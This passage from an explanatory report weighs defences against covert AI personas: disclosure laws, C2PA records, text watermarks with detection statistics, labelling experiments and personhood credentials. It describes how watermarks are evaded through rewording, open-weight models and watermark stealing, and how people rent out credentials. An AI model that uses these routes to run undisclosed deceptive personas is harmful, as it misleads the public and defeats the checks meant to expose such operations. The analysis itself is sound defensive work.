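| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it cover this persona? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Yes, if the operator aims it at people in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | Only if significant harm is likely |
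| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Yes, if it deceives Californians to influence a vote |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | No, because it leaves out text |
| US state deepfake laws | Mostly those who distribute the material | Usually not, because most concern images, audio and video |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and users | On Chinese platforms, but not on X or Facebook |
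| Danish bill | Whoever shares the imitation | No, because it protects appearance and voice |

Even where the law applies, it depends on the operator obeying it or on someone finding the operator. It has more effect on companies that sell AI services openly, since they have customers and assets to lose.

### Signed records and watermarks

Machine-readable marks come in two main forms. One is a signed provenance record attached to a file. The program or camera that makes an image computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It then adds a statement of how it made the image and signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither has changed since. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

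The signature proves who vouched for the file, not that its content is true, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a fake picture. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot omits it and many platforms delete it on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

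The other form is a watermark, a pattern inside the content that people do not notice but software can find. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with the EU's marking duty. Images, audio and video normally need both a signed record and a watermark. Ordinary text needs only the watermark, because a sentence copied into a comment box cannot carry a signed record.

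The pattern in text therefore has to lie in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and usually several would do. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A person who knows nothing of the lists will pick green about half the time. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens *G* among all the tokens *T* and works out how far the count is from what chance would produce:

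*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 60%. The last column shows roughly how often a human text of the same length would reach the same score by chance.

| Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Human texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 1.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | 1 in 400 |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | 1 in several billion |

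A single post of 40 tokens, the length in Musser's cost estimates, is too short for reliable watermark detection. Watermarked posts of that length score around 1.3, so a platform that acted on that score would miss about half of them and wrongly accuse a tenth of its human users. A stronger preference for green tokens would make the watermark easier to detect but could make the writing worse. Some text, such as a date or a quotation, can barely carry a watermark at any length because the model has no choice of words.

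The code of practice requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets as anything under 200 tokens. The code also states that the watermark may be less reliable in text just over the threshold than in very long text. On Freshfields' reading, the brief posts that make an opinion look popular would be exempt, while the median comment in the Zurich experiment, at about 300 tokens, would need a watermark.

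A platform could get around the length problem by testing an account's posts together. Fifty posts of 40 tokens make 2,000 tokens, and at the same 60% they would score 8.9, far higher than chance would likely produce. But this works only if the model's provider marks short text, which the code does not require.

Determined operators can also evade a watermark by having a second model reword the text, or by running an open-weight model with the watermark switched off. Someone who can forge a watermark could make a real person's words look machine-written. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović and colleagues spent less than $50 on queries to learn enough about a watermark to remove or imitate it, and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

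Checking is also slow for now, because fact-checkers have to upload an image to each AI company's checker in turn (IPTC, 2026). Companies that follow the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The code's section on marking has 95 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). DeepSeek, whose model IntelEye used, is not on the list. The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, but the companies most willing to mark their output already have investigators looking for covert operations.

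### Whether a label changes minds

A label may not make an AI-written message less persuasive, even when the reader sees it. Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

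The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Chen and colleagues' trial of a chatbot that claimed to be human had a similar result.

The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "made with AI" label would cause. The messages were also policy arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. Labels should matter more when readers have to trust the source. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found something similar with news in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, although the effect was a third as large as that of a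 "false" label. The AI label had the same effect on true headlines and on those written by humans.

Even a clear warning that a video is fake can fail to stop it from influencing viewers. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky found that many people who knew a video was fake were still influenced by its content when judging the person in it (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026).

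Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. In a 2020 study of warnings on false news, Pennycook and colleagues found that people rated headlines without a warning as more accurate when other headlines had one. AI labels might have a similar effect. If honest users label their AI-generated posts and covert operators do not, a fake persona posing as a survivor could seem more genuine than it would if nobody used labels.

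None of these experiments labeled invented personal testimony, where a label should help most because the testimony's credibility depends entirely on who is speaking.

### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterm elections that campaigns or their allies had made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads" (Fortune, October 2026).

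Many of these videos probably broke no rule, since not every state requires a label and some uses are harmless, such as replacing stock footage. The real share without disclosure could be higher, because researchers can count an undisclosed video only if they recognise it as AI. Campaign advertisers have legal reasons to identify themselves and a reputation to protect, so if most of them leave out the label, covert operators are unlikely to use one more often.

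### How a personhood credential works

People who use fake personas to deceive will not label them, so another option is to let real people prove that they are real. Researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations set out this idea in *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to track that person, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

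In a typical design this works as follows.

1. A woman goes to an issuer, which might be a government office that inspects her passport or a company that scans her eyes. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a public code derived from that number to a list of valid credentials.
3. When a website asks whether she is a person, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the website that she holds the secret behind one of the codes on the list, without revealing which one.
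4. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. She gets the same pseudonym every time she visits that website and an unrelated one everywhere else.
5. If she tries to open a second account, the website sees the same pseudonym again and can refuse, or allow her a fixed number of accounts.
6. The credential expires after a while and she has to renew it, which limits the damage if someone steals it.

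A proof-of-personhood credential lets a website confirm that a user is a person who has not signed up before, without learning her name. The issuer knows her name but not which websites she visits. If a website bans her, she cannot simply return with a new account, as banned operators routinely do today.

The limit affects a crowd of personas much more than a single one. An operator with one credential can still run one fake counsellor, but to run a thousand he needs a thousand people to enrol. He needs fewer people if the website accepts several issuers, because someone who enrols with five of them has five credentials that work there.

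### Exclusion, anonymity, renting and power

The most practical objection is that people will rent out their credentials. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person a digital ID. Press reports in 2023 described a black market where these IDs sold for about $30 each. At that price a thousand IDs would cost $30,000, compared with $260 for a thousand American phone codes at the average price the Cambridge researchers found. That would seriously hinder someone who wants a hundred thousand accounts, but IDs for thirty personas in a town's discussion group would cost only $900.

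Renewal and occasional face checks make renting harder because the seller has to keep cooperating. They don't stop an owner who is willing to keep cooperating, such as a "cyborg propaganda" volunteer or someone who lets an agent run their account.

The harm from excluding people is harder to estimate. The World Bank has estimated that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a damaged iris, no smartphone, or good reasons to avoid a government office. People without a credential would look suspicious on platforms that gave holders a badge, and they couldn't post on platforms that required a credential. Having several issuers with different methods would help, but it would loosen the limit on how many credentials each person can hold.

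A zero-knowledge proof does not guarantee anonymity, because the issuer still has a list of everyone who enrolled and people can reveal who they are by what they write. A limit of one account per person can also hurt people who have good reasons to open another. A teenager may want one account for school friends and another to ask about being gay, and a dissident may want to replace an account that the police have noticed. A website could allow each person three accounts, but then someone running fake personas would get three for every credential he rents.

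The most serious objection to proof of personhood may be the power it gives issuers. A government that decides who counts as a person online can refuse its critics or revoke their credentials, and a company with that role can raise its prices or change its terms. Adler and colleagues recognise this and favour a choice of issuers, including private ones. But websites would probably prefer to deal with one or two large issuers, just as most offer only a few ways to log in.

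### Credentials in use

World is the largest attempt to build something close to the design. By its own count, it had verified about 12 million people by spring 2025, and the owner of Tinder agreed to test World's ID on Japanese users. In many places World gave people cryptocurrency for being scanned, which is effective for enrolling them but makes it harder to get free consent. Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024, Brazil's authority banned the payments in January 2025, and a Kenyan court ordered the project to delete the data collected there.

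China introduced a national online identity system in July 2025. Users can sign up to a platform with a code from the state instead of a name and ID number. Officials describe the system as voluntary and good for privacy. It keeps personal details from companies, but the state knows who holds each code, so it fails Adler and colleagues' condition that nobody can trace the user.

Most verification on Western platforms is further from the design. LinkedIn checks government IDs through partner firms, which suits a site where people use their real names but would be useless to an abuse survivor who wants to stay anonymous. On X, people can buy a blue tick. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the tick misled users into thinking the company had checked who was behind an account. A cheap badge like this is worse than none, because an operator can buy credibility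 for a persona along with the account.

The EU is about to try this on a much larger scale. Each member state has to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the largest platforms will have to accept it from users who choose to log in that way. A wallet can confirm a single fact about its holder, such as being over 18, and the law provides for pseudonyms. Whether websites will be able to link a person's visits depends on technical choices still in dispute.

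The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 mention that these wallets could also let an AI agent carry a signed statement of what it is and whom it acts for. A platform that accepted both kinds of proof could separate accounts into verified people, declared AI agents and everyone else. Covert personas would mostly fall into the last group, along with every real person who could not or did not want to enrol.
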